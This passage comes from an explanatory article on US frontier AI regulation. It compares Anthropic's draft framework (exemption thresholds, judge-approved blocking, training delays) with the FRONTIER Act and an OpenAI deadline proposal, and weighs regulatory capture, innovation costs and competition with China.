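Le Pogam also argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The framework's thresholds partly address this concern, because a start-up could train a very large model without being covered if it earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research. But the exemption would also apply to a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to build one may fall and suggests that legislators might later use a capability threshold.

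Even if small companies are exempt, the suspicion remains that large ones will write lenient rules for themselves. Neely argues that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can meet. Anthropic's draft fits that description in some respects, since the government could block a model only if a catastrophe were imminent and a judge agreed. The five principles are harder to explain that way, because they would delay Anthropic's own research and let officials stop its training runs, though they would do the same to its rivals.

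How much a delay harms innovation depends heavily on whether rivals face the same rules. Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so a company that waits alone can fall behind quickly. A legal waiting period would delay every American developer near the frontier, but could still help Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. He argues that the United States has other ways to slow China, including tighter controls on chips.

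The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both explicitly weigh lost benefits. The FRONTIER Act would do this in its test for safeguards, and Anthropic's draft would do it in the judge's decision. This weighing wouldn't help a developer whose regulator is merely slow. OpenAI's deadline would help, but it would also let a dangerous model through if CAISI was too short of staff to meet it.
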